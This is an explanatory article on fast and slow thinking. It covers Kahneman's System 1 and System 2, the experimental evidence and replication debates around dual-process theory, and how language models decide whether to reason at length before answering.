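# Fast and slow thinking, and how a system can tell when it needs to think longer

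## What are fast and slow thinking, and what has to be decided?

Fast and slow thinking are popular names for two ways people make judgments. Fast thinking is automatic and takes almost no effort. Slow thinking is deliberate, takes concentration, and has a reputation for being more reliable. In psychology, a dual-process theory explains judgment by how the two interact. The best-known version comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who received the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and explained the theory for general readers in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Engineers have since applied these terms to language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which can answer immediately or write out pages of reasoning first.

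A puzzle that Kahneman's collaborator Shane Frederick used in his research shows fast and slow thinking giving different answers. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? For almost everyone, 10 cents comes to mind, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1, so 2b + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs five cents.

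Kahneman (2003) explains in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* that the wrong answer is tempting because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right price for a ball. He reports that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave a wrong answer. All of these students could do the arithmetic. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, found that people do far better on a problem with the same algebra, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. That problem has no tempting wrong answer, so people work it out. Frederick also found that some people had crossed out 10 cents in the margins of their answer sheets and written 5 cents next to it, while nobody had done the reverse. This suggests that many of those who got the puzzle right thought of the wrong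 answer first.

### System 1 and System 2

Kahneman calls the two modes System 1 and System 2. System 1 works quickly and automatically, with little effort and no feeling of being in control. People use it to finish the phrase "bread and…", hear hostility in a voice, know that 2 + 2 is 4, drive on an empty road and, if they are chess masters, find a strong move. System 2 handles tasks that need attention and are done worse without it, such as filling in a tax form, parking in a narrow space or multiplying 17 by 24. People who do that multiplication in their heads have to recall a procedure, carry out its steps in order and remember the intermediate results. Their pupils widen until they find the answer (408) or give up.

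Kahneman argues that effort is the most useful sign of which system is at work, because the total capacity for effort is limited. Two effortful tasks interfere with each other, whereas an effortless one combines easily with others. A driver can chat on an empty highway but should not multiply 17 by 24 while turning left across heavy traffic.

Some of System 1's fast answers come from skill built by long practice. Others come from what Kahneman calls a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often answers an easier question than the one asked. Kahneman tells of a chief investment officer who had put tens of millions of dollars into Ford stock after an automobile show impressed him. The officer needed to judge whether the stock was cheap, but had in effect answered whether he liked the cars. A chess master's move and the officer's purchase both come to mind quickly and easily, so a person can't tell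 from speed alone whether an answer comes from skill or from a heuristic.

How the two systems work together is the subject of the book's opening chapter, which *Scientific American* reprinted. In the account that Kahneman, in *Of 2 Minds*, gives there, System 1 runs all the time and keeps supplying impressions, intuitions and impulses. System 2 normally idles. It accepts most of these suggestions with little or no change, at which point an impression becomes a belief and an impulse becomes an action. It can also correct or overrule them. Kahneman names several occasions on which System 2 comes into play:

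- System 1 has no answer to offer, as with 17 × 24.
- Something violates a person's expectations, such as a cat that barks.
- A person senses a mistake about to happen, such as an offensive remark on the tip of the tongue.

The bat-and-ball problem sets off none of these alarms. An answer comes to mind, nothing about it is surprising, and it does not feel like a mistake. People who say 10 cents have accepted that answer without checking it, although checking would have taken them a few seconds.

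In a section headed "Useful Fictions", Kahneman warns that the two systems are fictitious characters. They are not systems in the usual sense of things with interacting parts, and no region of the brain houses either one. He admits that his colleagues consider it a sin to describe the mind this way, because it seems to explain what a person does by what little people inside the head do. He defends "System 2 calculates products" as shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort, goes badly during a left turn in traffic and comes with dilated pupils. He keeps the characters because readers follow a story about agents more easily than a list of properties.

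If System 1 and System 2 are only descriptions, then a sentence like "System 2 detects an error and takes over" describes an event without explaining how it happens. Something in the person has to register that the quick answer is not good enough, and the two-system description doesn't identify what does this. The switch problem is to explain what makes a thinker move from a quick response to deliberation, and back.

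### Where the labels come from

The idea that there are two kinds of thinking is ancient, but the modern theories of reasoning date from the 1970s and 1980s. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, trace them to work that includes a 1975 paper by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans, which treated the reasons people give for their answers as rationalisations, made with little insight into the thinking that produced the answers. Research on attention separately arrived at a similar division. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, studied people searching for letters and digits on a screen. They distinguished controlled processing, which demands attention and usually handles one item at a time, from automatic processing, which runs in parallel and is hard to suppress once learned. Long, consistent practice turned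 controlled processing into automatic processing. In 1996 Steven Sloman distinguished an "associative system" from a "rule-based system". Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, listed a dozen such theories in a table and gave the two columns deliberately neutral headings, System 1 and System 2, which Kahneman adopted. (Evans and Stanovich date the labels to Stanovich's own work of 1999.) By 2013 both Evans and Stanovich had returned to the older terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, because "System 1" suggests a single system and they think there are many. Researchers still dispute whether there are two distinct kinds of process at all.

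### What a language model does when it answers

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that are set during training. It handles text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce the next token, the network turns each token in the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different parts of the text and passes its results to the next layer. The network then outputs a probability for every token that could follow. A program picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. Each run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and the model makes one for every token it writes.

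In the standard design, a model has a fixed number of layers, so it has the same number of successive steps for a hard question as for a trivial one. If a user asks for the price of the ball and allows only a number as the reply, the model has to do all the working-out within the layers of the pass that produces the number.

A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, loosens this limit. In the bat-and-ball problem, the model might write that the ball costs b, the bat costs b + 1, and together they cost 2b + 1. Each token becomes part of the input to every later pass, so the pass that writes "b = 0.05" can use the equation already written instead of deriving it again. A calculation too long for one pass can spread over hundreds. A thousand tokens of reasoning take a thousand passes, so the time, electricity and money used grow in proportion. Errors carry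 forward too, because an early mistake also becomes input to every later pass.

Users can often get a chain of thought from an ordinary language model by asking it to work step by step. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain before it answers, without being asked. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of chain that ended in a right answer more likely. The resulting chains can run to many thousands of tokens and often include checks, second attempts and changes of method.

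Kahneman's definitions, as they stand, do not support calling a model's direct answer System 1 and its chain of thought System 2. He defines System 2 by attention, effort and the feeling of being in control, and the evidence he cites for effort, such as wide pupils and clumsy driving, has no obvious counterpart in a neural network. A person who blurts out 10 cents and a model that outputs it may be wrong for unrelated reasons, and whether the reasons are similar would have to be tested by experiment.

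### The decision

People and language models share a practical problem, whether or not they work in similar ways. A quick response to a task takes almost no effort, while a slower one takes much more work and may be better or may come out the same. Whoever chooses between them doesn't know what the slower process would find, which would settle the choice, because finding out requires doing the slow work.

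Always thinking slowly is impractical. Kahneman says that constantly questioning our own thoughts would be impossibly tedious, and that System 2 is far too slow to make routine decisions. As a compromise, he advises learning to recognise situations in which mistakes are likely and trying harder when the stakes are high. This is sensible, but it leaves open how to recognise those situations.

Some tasks make it easy to recognize that you need to think longer. Frederick contrasts the bat and ball puzzle with finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. No number springs to mind for the root (138.43), so it is clear that finding it will take work. The bat and ball puzzle gives no such signal because a number does spring to mind. The puzzle also seemed easier to the people who got it wrong. When Frederick asked respondents what share of other people would solve it, those who had answered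 10 cents guessed 92 percent, and those who had correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent.

Frederick also observes that nearly everyone who does not say 10 cents says 5 cents, so in this puzzle noticing the mistake amounts to solving it. Finding out whether to think longer therefore takes about as much effort as the thinking itself. In other tasks, a wrong answer can be easier to spot. Most people can see without any calculation that 17 × 24 is neither 123 nor 12,609, although they cannot rule out 568 at a glance. The less effort it takes to check an answer compared with producing one, the better the chance of deciding well whether to think longer.

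The decision can fall at three different moments, which differ in what the chooser knows and in how much effort has already gone.

In mode selection, the choice between a direct answer and a period of thought is made from the task alone, before there is any response. The chooser has only the wording, the type of problem, what is at stake and past experience with similar questions to go on. The bat-and-ball problem looks like shop arithmetic, so a quick reply seems enough. Kahneman remarks that the situation itself offers one clue that it isn't, since people might wonder why anyone would put so obvious a question in a questionnaire. For a language model, either the model itself or a separate program that reads the incoming question can make the choice.

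The decision to think longer can come after a quick answer. The person or system can then consider how easily the answer came, how sure it feels, and whether it passes a rough check. With a language model, a program can look at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, or have it answer several times and see whether the answers agree. In Kahneman's theory, people make the decision at this point. Evans and Stanovich call theories of this kind default-interventionist, because fast processing supplies a default answer and slow processing may or may not intervene. In Sloman's theory, both kinds of processing run from the start, so deliberation needs no decision to start it, and the question is which result prevails when they conflict. The weakness of deciding after a quick answer is that a wrong answer can feel as solid as a right one, as Frederick's 92 percent result shows.

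The decision can also come during the thinking, when the choice is whether to continue or stop. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 who has worked out that 17 × 20 = 340 knows that only 17 × 4 remains to be added, so the answer can't be 568. If the question was whether the product exceeds 300, they can stop there. In a language model, stopping a chain of thought once more of it seems unlikely to help is called early exit. Underthinking is stopping before the task has had the computation it needs, and overthinking is continuing after more computation has stopped helping. Telling them apart while the chain is still running requires estimating how much the next stretch of reasoning would add.

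## What is the evidence that people think in two modes?

Psychologists cannot directly observe a person switching from fast to slow thinking, so they look for indirect signs. Most of their experiments use problems like the bat-and-ball problem, in which a tempting answer competes with one that logic or arithmetic supports. Researchers usually call the tempting answer intuitive and the supported one deliberate. The experiments test whether people reach the first by intuition and the second by deliberation, as those names imply.

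If people think in two modes, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate, those who give the deliberate answer should take longer and tend to have more mental capacity than those who don't. Hurrying or distracting people should make the deliberate answer rarer, and the effort of reaching it should produce physical signs. Early studies found all of this. Later, larger studies found much smaller effects, and a newer kind of experiment suggests that many people reach the deliberate answer without deliberating.

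### Who gives the deliberate answer

Frederick added two problems with a similar trap to the bat-and-ball problem and called the three the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the first, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, but the tempting answer is 100. In the second, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is how long it takes to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles on the last day, but the tempting answer is 24. Frederick proposed that the test measures the ability or disposition to resist giving the first response that comes to mind.

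He gave the test to 3,428 people in 35 studies, most of them students at American universities. They averaged 1.24 correct answers out of three. A third of them got none right, and 17 percent got all three. Students at MIT averaged 2.18 and students at the University of Toledo 0.57. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the SAT and 0.46 with the ACT, the two main American college entrance exams, and 0.43 with a 12-minute intelligence test that employers use. Of those who got all three problems right, 60 percent said they would rather have $3,800 next month than $3,400 this month, compared with 35 percent of those who got none right.

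The same pattern appears outside arithmetic. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews the evidence on logic, moral dilemmas and sharing money with strangers. In all three areas, early studies found that people who gave the supposedly deliberate response took longer and scored higher on tests of ability. A typical moral dilemma asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. Dual-process theorists attribute "yes" to deliberately weighing the consequences and "no" to an intuitive aversion to doing harm. For sharing, theorists disagree about which response is the deliberate one. Some think people have to deliberate to restrain selfish impulses, while others think people share on impulse and become selfish when they reflect.

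These correlations are real, but they have other possible explanations. A person might solve the lily-pad problem by being good at mathematics, with no impulse to overcome. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, point out that all the items require numerical ability and that it is unclear how much of the test's predictive power comes from that and how much from reflection. Frederick's own figures are consistent with this explanation, since his test correlated 0.46 with the mathematics section of the SAT but only 0.24 with the verbal section and 0.22 with a questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, mention work by Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, who found that Frederick's problems group statistically with ordinary mathematics questions that have no tempting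 wrong answer. Lawson and colleagues add that something like education or temperament could make people both more reflective and better informed, in which case reflection might not be what produces the right answers.

### Taking away time or attention

An experimenter can get closer to a cause by interfering with deliberation and seeing which answers suffer. Much of this work uses syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises. The participant has to accept the premises as true and judge only whether the conclusion follows. Here is one that De Neys used:

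- All mammals can walk.
- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore, whales can walk.

If all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales can walk. Many people reject this argument because they know that whales can't walk. Psychologists call this tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable belief bias. For comparison, De Neys also used syllogisms on which belief and logic agree, such as "all fruits can be eaten, hamburgers can be eaten, therefore hamburgers are fruits". That conclusion doesn't follow and nobody believes it, so a person can correctly reject it without using logic.

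In *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), De Neys gave eight syllogisms, four of each type, to 308 first-year psychology students at the University of Leuven. Before each syllogism, some students saw a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid for less than a second and had to reproduce it after answering. Others had an easy pattern of three dots in a row, and the rest had none. The dots were meant to occupy working memory, which holds a small amount of information while people use it and which deliberate reasoning is supposed to need. De Neys had already measured each student's working memory by having them remember words while doing simple sums.

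Remembering the dots made no difference to students' performance on syllogisms where belief and logic agreed. When the two conflicted, performance fell steadily as the memory task got harder. With the hard pattern, it was 13 percent lower than with no pattern among the students with the largest working memories, 16 percent lower in the middle group and 22 percent lower among those with the smallest. If the dots had merely made the problems harder to read and understand, students would also have done worse when belief and logic agreed.

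Every group got worse, so De Neys also concluded that even students with small working memories had been trying to reason logically, though with less success. If they had been relying purely on intuition, the dots would not have made them do worse. The differences between the three drops were too small to be statistically reliable, so the experiment does not show that distraction hurts some people more than others.

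Other experiments have used a time limit instead of a memory task. When people had to judge each syllogism within 10 seconds, they made fewer logically correct decisions and relied more on whether they believed the conclusion. Both kinds of experiment are better evidence than the correlations, because the experimenter decides who is hurried or distracted. They show that some correct answers depend on time and free attention. Finding out whether most do requires measuring how many correct answers people still give when they have neither.

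### Effort in the pupil

Kahneman's observation that pupils widen during mental effort goes back to experiments he and Beatty ran in the 1960s, which Beatty (1980) describes in *A Pupillometric Index of Operator Workload*. Students listened to a string of up to seven digits, waited two seconds and repeated it at one digit per second. Their pupils widened a little with each digit they heard and narrowed with each digit they spoke, so they were widest when the students were holding the whole string in memory. In a harder version, students had to add 1 to each of four digits, so they would hear 3816 and say 4927. That version produced the most errors and the widest pupils of all the memory tasks.

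In 1967, Kahneman, Beatty and Irwin Pollack had people detect a visual signal while doing the digit task. The larger people's pupils were, the more the digit task interfered with detecting the signal. This links pupil size to the limited capacity for effort that Kahneman treats as the mark of System 2.

The research on mental arithmetic began with Eckhard Hess and his colleague Polt, who reported in 1964 that the pupils of five people widened by an average of 10.8 percent while multiplying 7 by 8 and 21.6 percent while multiplying 16 by 23. In *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess* (2021), de Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 182 engineering students in Delft and a much faster eye tracker. Pupils again widened more for harder products in the last two and a half seconds before the answer, but the difference was far smaller. They widened by 9.1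 percent for 7 × 8 and 12.5 percent for 16 × 23.

When de Winter and colleagues instead compared pupils three seconds after each problem appeared, the order reversed. Pupils had widened by 10.7 percent for 7 × 8 and only 7.8 percent for 16 × 23. They propose that an easy product causes a short, strong burst of effort followed by recovery, while a hard one keeps people working for longer. They also warn that a longer calculation gives the pupil more time to reach a high peak by chance, so comparing peaks tends to exaggerate the difference in difficulty.

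The pupil experiments are the most direct evidence that mental arithmetic places a physical demand on people. They are weaker evidence for two separate modes, because pupil size changes by degrees, with no point that marks where fast thinking ends and slow thinking starts. Beatty reports slight widening when people detect a faint sound, more when they compare two tones of nearly equal pitch, and more again when they work on demanding problems. De Winter and colleagues found that emotionally arousing words also widen the pupil.

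### What larger studies found

The experiments that limit deliberation have only partly held up. De Neys lists recent studies and large replications, in reasoning, moral judgment and sharing, that found weak effects or none. He also cites a 2019 meta-analysis by David Rand, which found that limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition raised the share of generous choices by 3.1 percent on average. That supports the view that people are more generous on impulse, but the difference is small.

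Lawson and colleagues ran one of the largest studies of reasoning, with 1,706 participants and 23,292 answers. They published their questions and analysis plan in advance, which prevents researchers from picking the most flattering analysis afterwards. The problems covered six well-known errors of statistical judgment. One was Kahneman and Amos Tversky's Linda problem, which describes a bright, outspoken woman who cared about discrimination as a student and asks people to rank several statements about her by probability. Most people rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", although the first can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

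Earlier experiments had mostly compared hurried people either with people told to take their time or with people given no instruction. Lawson and colleagues knew of no decision-making experiment that included all three groups, so it was unclear whether hurrying hurt performance, taking time improved it, or both. Their experiment included all three groups. Thinking fast clearly hurt performance, but the evidence that thinking slowly helped a little was doubtful. The gap between the fast and slow groups was about as large as the gap between people one point apart on Frederick's test. De Neys reports that thinking fast lowered accuracy from 62 to 52 percent.

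A ten-point fall matters to anyone who has to make decisions under pressure. But the hurried participants still got more than half of the problems right, even though the problems were chosen because they tempt people into error. If correct answers needed slow thinking, the hurried participants should have made far more mistakes.

Telling people to slow down has a weak effect because extra time helps only those who know the rule that the problem calls for. Lawson and colleagues build this explanation into their study. They give the example of a person asked which is most probable: that a staircase has five steps, that it is carpeted, or that it has five steps and is carpeted. Someone who doesn't think in terms of combined events may choose the last option, even though no stereotype suggests it, and thinking for longer may only lead them to apply the wrong method more carefully. The researchers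 tested whether participants could apply each rule to simple questions like this one, and found that knowing the rule improved performance in its own right.

### The priming studies in Kahneman's book

The part of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that has fared worst concerns a different claim, about how much System 1 affects people's behaviour without their knowledge. Kahneman devoted much of a chapter to social priming, the idea that incidental words or images can influence what people do in this way. In the best-known experiment, by John Bargh and colleagues, students who had just made sentences out of words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", walked more slowly down a corridor. Kahneman wrote that disbelief in such results was not an option.

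In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues in Brussels repeated the walking experiment, timing people with infrared sensors. They found slower walking only when the experimenters had been led to expect it. The same year Kahneman wrote an open letter warning priming researchers of a coming "train wreck" and urging them to coordinate checks of one another's results. In 2017 Ulrich Schimmack and colleagues published a statistical analysis of the studies cited in the chapter and concluded that most of the support for them was unreliable. Kahneman replied in a comment on their blog that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few participants to give dependable results. He admitted the irony that his first paper with Tversky had been about misplaced trust in small samples.

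These failures undermine much of Kahneman's evidence that trivial cues can steer behaviour without people noticing. They do not weaken the evidence from the bat-and-ball problem, belief bias or the widening of the pupil, because that evidence does not depend on priming.

### Answering twice

All the experiments on reasoning described so far compare different people, or the same people on different problems. To find out whether a particular person reached the right answer by correcting a wrong one, a researcher needs two answers from that person to the same problem. In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced the two-response method to get them. A participant reads a problem and gives the first answer that comes to mind as quickly as possible. The problem then reappears, and the participant can think for as long as they like before giving a final answer. To keep participants from deliberating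 before the first answer, experimenters usually impose a short deadline, a memory task like De Neys's dots, or both.

Kahneman's account predicts that nearly everyone who ends up saying the ball costs 5 cents will first have given a wrong answer, usually 10 cents, and then corrected it by deliberating.

In four experiments with hundreds of people, published in 2017, Bence Bago and De Neys found that most of those who finished with the logical answer had given it at the start, rather than correcting a wrong first answer. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, summarised the result as showing that System 2 rarely overrules System 1. Bago and De Neys found the same for the bat-and-ball problem in 2019, and De Neys lists several other groups that have found it on classic reasoning tasks. It also holds for moral dilemmas and for decisions about sharing money. Most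 people who finally approve of sacrificing one person to save five, or who keep the money, had already made that choice under pressure a moment earlier.

The crossed-out answers on Frederick's test papers show that some people correct a wrong first answer, as some also do in the two-response experiments. But the papers can't show how many people think of 5 cents immediately, because those people have nothing to cross out.

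The finding concerns only the people who end up right, so it does not mean that most people are right at first. Many people get these problems wrong at the start, and the two-response results show that few of them use the extra time to correct their answer. Many of the studies also lack a control group that answers only once and without pressure, so it is hard to know whether having to give a quick answer first makes people less willing to change their minds.

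People who give the tempting wrong answer may still sense that another answer is possible. In one problem, a person wins a prize by drawing a red marble from either a small tray, where 1 marble in 10 is red, or a large one, where 9 in 100 are. The small tray gives the better chance, 10 percent against 9, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. Researchers compare this with a control problem in which 11 of the large tray's 100 marbles are red, so it offers both more red marbles and the better chance. De Neys reports that people who choose the large tray in both problems usually take longer and are less confident when it is the wrong choice. This also happens when people are under time pressure or have to hold something else in memory, which suggests that the proportions influenced them somewhat without deliberation. He notes that a few studies did not find the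 effect.

### Can some answers only come from deliberation?

All these results cast doubt on an assumption that De Neys calls exclusivity. It holds that when a tempting answer conflicts with a better one, intuition can't produce the better one, so people have to switch to slow thinking to get it. The assumption covers only problems built around such a conflict, such as the whale syllogism and the trays of marbles. It allows that intuition can be right elsewhere, as when an adult sees at once that 9 is more than 1. Exclusivity offers a neat explanation for why people get the conflict problems wrong, which is that they avoid the effort of slow thinking and settle for the answer that came first.

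De Neys concludes that the evidence does not solidly support exclusivity, even on the problems that dual-process theorists chose as their best examples. He accepts that the meta-analyses and the two-response studies both show that deliberation sometimes produces the better answer, but he considers this the exception. Thompson et al. (2018) reach a similar position on belief bias, arguing that answers based on logic and answers based on belief can both come quickly. This is a problem for the many explanations that distinguish the two by speed. They acknowledge that dual-process theorists such as Evans and Stanovich no longer claim that logical answers always require slow processing.

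Long practice, which made Shiffrin and Schneider's search tasks automatic, may be one reason people can answer such problems quickly and correctly. An adult who has spent years at school comparing fractions or checking sums may no longer have to work out that 1 in 10 is a better chance than 9 in 100. If so, whether a problem needs slow thinking depends on the person as well as the problem.

A defender of exclusivity can reply that the participants must have deliberated a little before their first answer, despite the deadline and the dot-memory task. De Neys points out that the earlier experiments in favour of exclusivity relied on the same deadlines and memory tasks, usually one at a time, whereas the two-response studies have often combined them. Anyone who rejects these methods as too lenient therefore has to reject much of the original evidence for exclusivity. Shortening the deadline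 or making the memory task harder has also generally left the two-response results unchanged.

De Neys concedes, though, that no experiment of this kind can conclusively refute exclusivity. Dual-process theory does not specify how short a time limit or how heavy a memory load rules out deliberation, so when people give the better answer under pressure, a critic can always say that the pressure was too light. He therefore also argues, without relying on experiments, that if intuition could not produce the better answer, it would be hard to explain how anyone could know when to start deliberating.

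## Are there really two systems, and is the slow one more reliable?

Kahneman describes two systems that differ in many ways, including speed, effort and reliability. An experiment can confirm one of these differences without confirming the others, so psychologists still argue about whether the traits really form two sets and whether slow thinking is more reliable.

### Do the traits go together?

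Dual-process theorists often describe a judgment as quick or slow, effortless or effortful, unconscious or conscious, associative or rule-based, heuristic or analytic, and error-prone or rational. These six pairs of traits allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only two would ever occur if every judgment came from one of two systems, each with its full set of traits. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) make this point in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* and add that nobody has seriously tested whether the other 62 occur. They draw on a 2009 critique by Keren and Schul, who objected that traits such as speed and ease vary by degrees and separately from each other, and that the two supposed systems do not work independently.

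Some of the other combinations do seem to occur. Believing a claim because an expert made it is a rule of thumb, so it ought to belong to System 1. When persuasion experiments described the speaker's expertise in a single line of text, people relied on this rule mainly when they had little attention or motivation to spare, as a two-system theorist would expect. Kruglanski and his colleagues then made people work out the speaker's expertise from a long curriculum vitae. Applying the same rule was now hard work, and people relied on it mainly when they had plenty of attention and motivation.

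Kruglanski and Gigerenzer conclude that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow if-then rules, and sometimes the same rules. A fielder catches a high ball by watching it and adjusting running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. Most fielders do this without thinking. Sailors learn the same rule deliberately to avoid collisions, changing course if another boat stays at a constant angle.

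In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) make a similar objection about whether a process is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient (using little attention). They argue that the division into two types lacks evidence, contradicts well-established findings and is incoherent.

### Evans and Stanovich's reply

Evans and Stanovich agree that the traits often don't occur together. They say that the critics are attacking a generic theory that no particular theorist holds, and that no theory in psychology could meet the standard that only two of the 64 possible combinations of traits occur. In their view, a few features define the two types of processing, and the rest only tend to accompany them.

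| | Type 1 processing | Type 2 processing |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; keeps suppositions separate from beliefs |
| Common but not defining | Fast, unconscious, associative, often biased | Slow, conscious, rule-based, often correct |

An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears, without the person deciding to run it. Cognitive decoupling is Stanovich's term for keeping suppositions separate from beliefs. People have to do this with the whale syllogism, where they reason from a premise they know to be false.

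Evans and Stanovich also distinguish types of processing from modes, which are styles of Type 2 thinking. A person can apply a rule slowly and carefully, quickly and casually, or anywhere in between. Evidence that thinking varies by degrees doesn't refute their claim that there are two types, because they expect that variation within Type 2.

In response, the critics asked what the theory still predicts. Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson defended the theory in a 2018 letter, writing that it could rest on a single either-or feature. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a feature unrelated to speed, effort, awareness or error can't predict anything. They also quoted passages in which their opponents still described Type 1 as fast and Type 2 as slow and demanding.

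The two-system theory still makes some predictions, contrary to the objection that it has none left. If some answers need working memory, then filling people's working memory should make those answers less common without affecting others, as De Neys's experiment with the dots found. Evans and Stanovich also expect Type 2 processing to be slow and to work better in people who score high on intelligence tests, because it depends on working memory, and they specify when these links should disappear. For example, people's ability makes much less difference on a logic problem when a realistic setting makes the answer easy to see.

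But the reply narrows the theory a great deal. On the new definition, a fast or wrong answer need not come from Type 1 processing, so an observer can no longer tell from speed or error alone which type produced an answer. *The dual-process turn* (2016), which argues that these defences fail, describes Evans and Stanovich as having abandoned the distinction between System 1 and System 2.

Even the new definition is imprecise. Evans and Stanovich write that autonomous processes make "minimal demands" on working memory, but they don't say how large a demand can be and still count as minimal. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer had already complained that nobody had seriously tried to set such cut-offs. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior*, a commentary on De Neys's work, recommends testing which features each process has rather than assuming them from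 its label.

### What would settle the dispute?

Experiments with deadlines and memory tasks can't show which view is right, because both predict the results. Evans and Stanovich say that distraction blocks Type 2 processing, so people fall back on their beliefs. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer say that belief and logic supply two conflicting rules, and that distracted people can apply only the easier one.

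Evans and Stanovich find stronger support in brain imaging, which shows different areas active when people judge syllogisms by logic than when they judge them by belief. If one mechanism produced both kinds of judgment, we might expect more effort simply to raise activity in the same areas. The difference is evidence that logical answers involve an additional process, but a one-process theorist can reply that different rules may use different parts of the brain.

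A better test is whether people change their method when they deliberate. If there are two kinds of thinking, people who slow down should switch to a different method, such as considering the evidence one piece at a time. If there is one kind, they should use the same method for longer or with different settings.

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, compared intuitive and deliberate choices among 128 people. Participants chose which of two shares would do better, based on good or bad forecasts from four experts with stated track records, such as 80 correct predictions out of 100. Each person made 60 choices. One group was told to decide spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. The deliberate group averaged 9.2 seconds per choice and made the choice that probability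 theory favours 91 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87 percent for the quick group.

The researchers then compared models of how people might have combined the forecasts. Three worked in steps. One followed the best expert who favoured one share over the other, one counted the good forecasts, and one weighted each forecast by the expert's record and added them up. The alternative was a network in which all the forecasts influence the choice at once. The network adjusts back and forth until it favours one share and the evidence for it.

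The network best explained the choices, response times and confidence of 59 percent of participants. Weighting and adding best explained those of 28 percent, and the simpler rules those of the remaining 13 percent. These shares did not differ reliably between the groups. The network also predicted response times and confidence better in the deliberate group, though it should have predicted them worse there if deliberation means switching to a step-by-step method.

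This is good evidence that people can weigh several clues in the same way whether they hurry or not, but it is weaker evidence about other tasks. Forst and Glöckner accept that their result does not rule out a different kind of process, and their task gave people little need for one. All the forecasts were on the screen, and people did not have to suppose anything they disbelieved to choose between the shares. A change of method is more likely to show up in a task such as multiplying 17 by 24, which has to be done one step at a time. Purcell (2025) reports early results from reasoning problems that also suggest the same mechanisms may lie behind both modes, though further checks are still under way.

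In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, De Neys argues that psychologists should stop debating whether there are two systems, because no good evidence currently settles the question and the answer would make no difference to them. Dewey replied that the answer would matter if they asked instead whether thinking carries out one type of algorithm or two. She proposed testing whether people bring extra mental resources to a problem all at once or gradually, but in *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models Debate*, De Neys doubted that this would settle the question.

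Finding out whether people add mental resources gradually or all at once may not settle whether there are two systems. If people added them gradually, Evans and Stanovich could call this variation within Type 2 thinking. If people added them all at once, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer could call this a switch from an easy rule to a hard one. The two sides would first have to agree on which results would count against each view.

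### Is slow thinking more reliable?

Slowing down can help a little on problems with a definite right answer, as it did in Forst and Glöckner's experiment. But Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that Type 1 processing causes all errors and Type 2 processing always leads to correct answers.

Sometimes people use slow thinking to defend an answer they already have. In a problem Wason devised, four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, D, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The task is to decide which cards you must turn over to test the rule.

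The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. About 10 percent of people get this right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions those cards. Turning over the 3 can't help, since the rule allows any letter on its back. Yet people who choose the 3 justify their choice by appealing to the logic of the task. Evans and Stanovich know of no case in which someone explained a wrong answer by saying they had matched the cards to the rule. So a careful explanation is weak evidence that careful thinking produced the answer.

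Deliberation can also go wrong when people look for the wrong things. Evans and Stanovich describe how people's beliefs influence which possibilities they search for when they test an argument, so their effort becomes one-sided.

In some skills, extra thought makes performance worse. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer describe experiments in which golfers had to pay attention to the sequence of movements in their swing. This made novices more accurate but experienced players less accurate. The experienced players had learned their swing by attending to its parts, but no longer needed to. In another study, experienced handball players made better judgments about a game scene when they had no time to think than when they could inspect it for 45 seconds.

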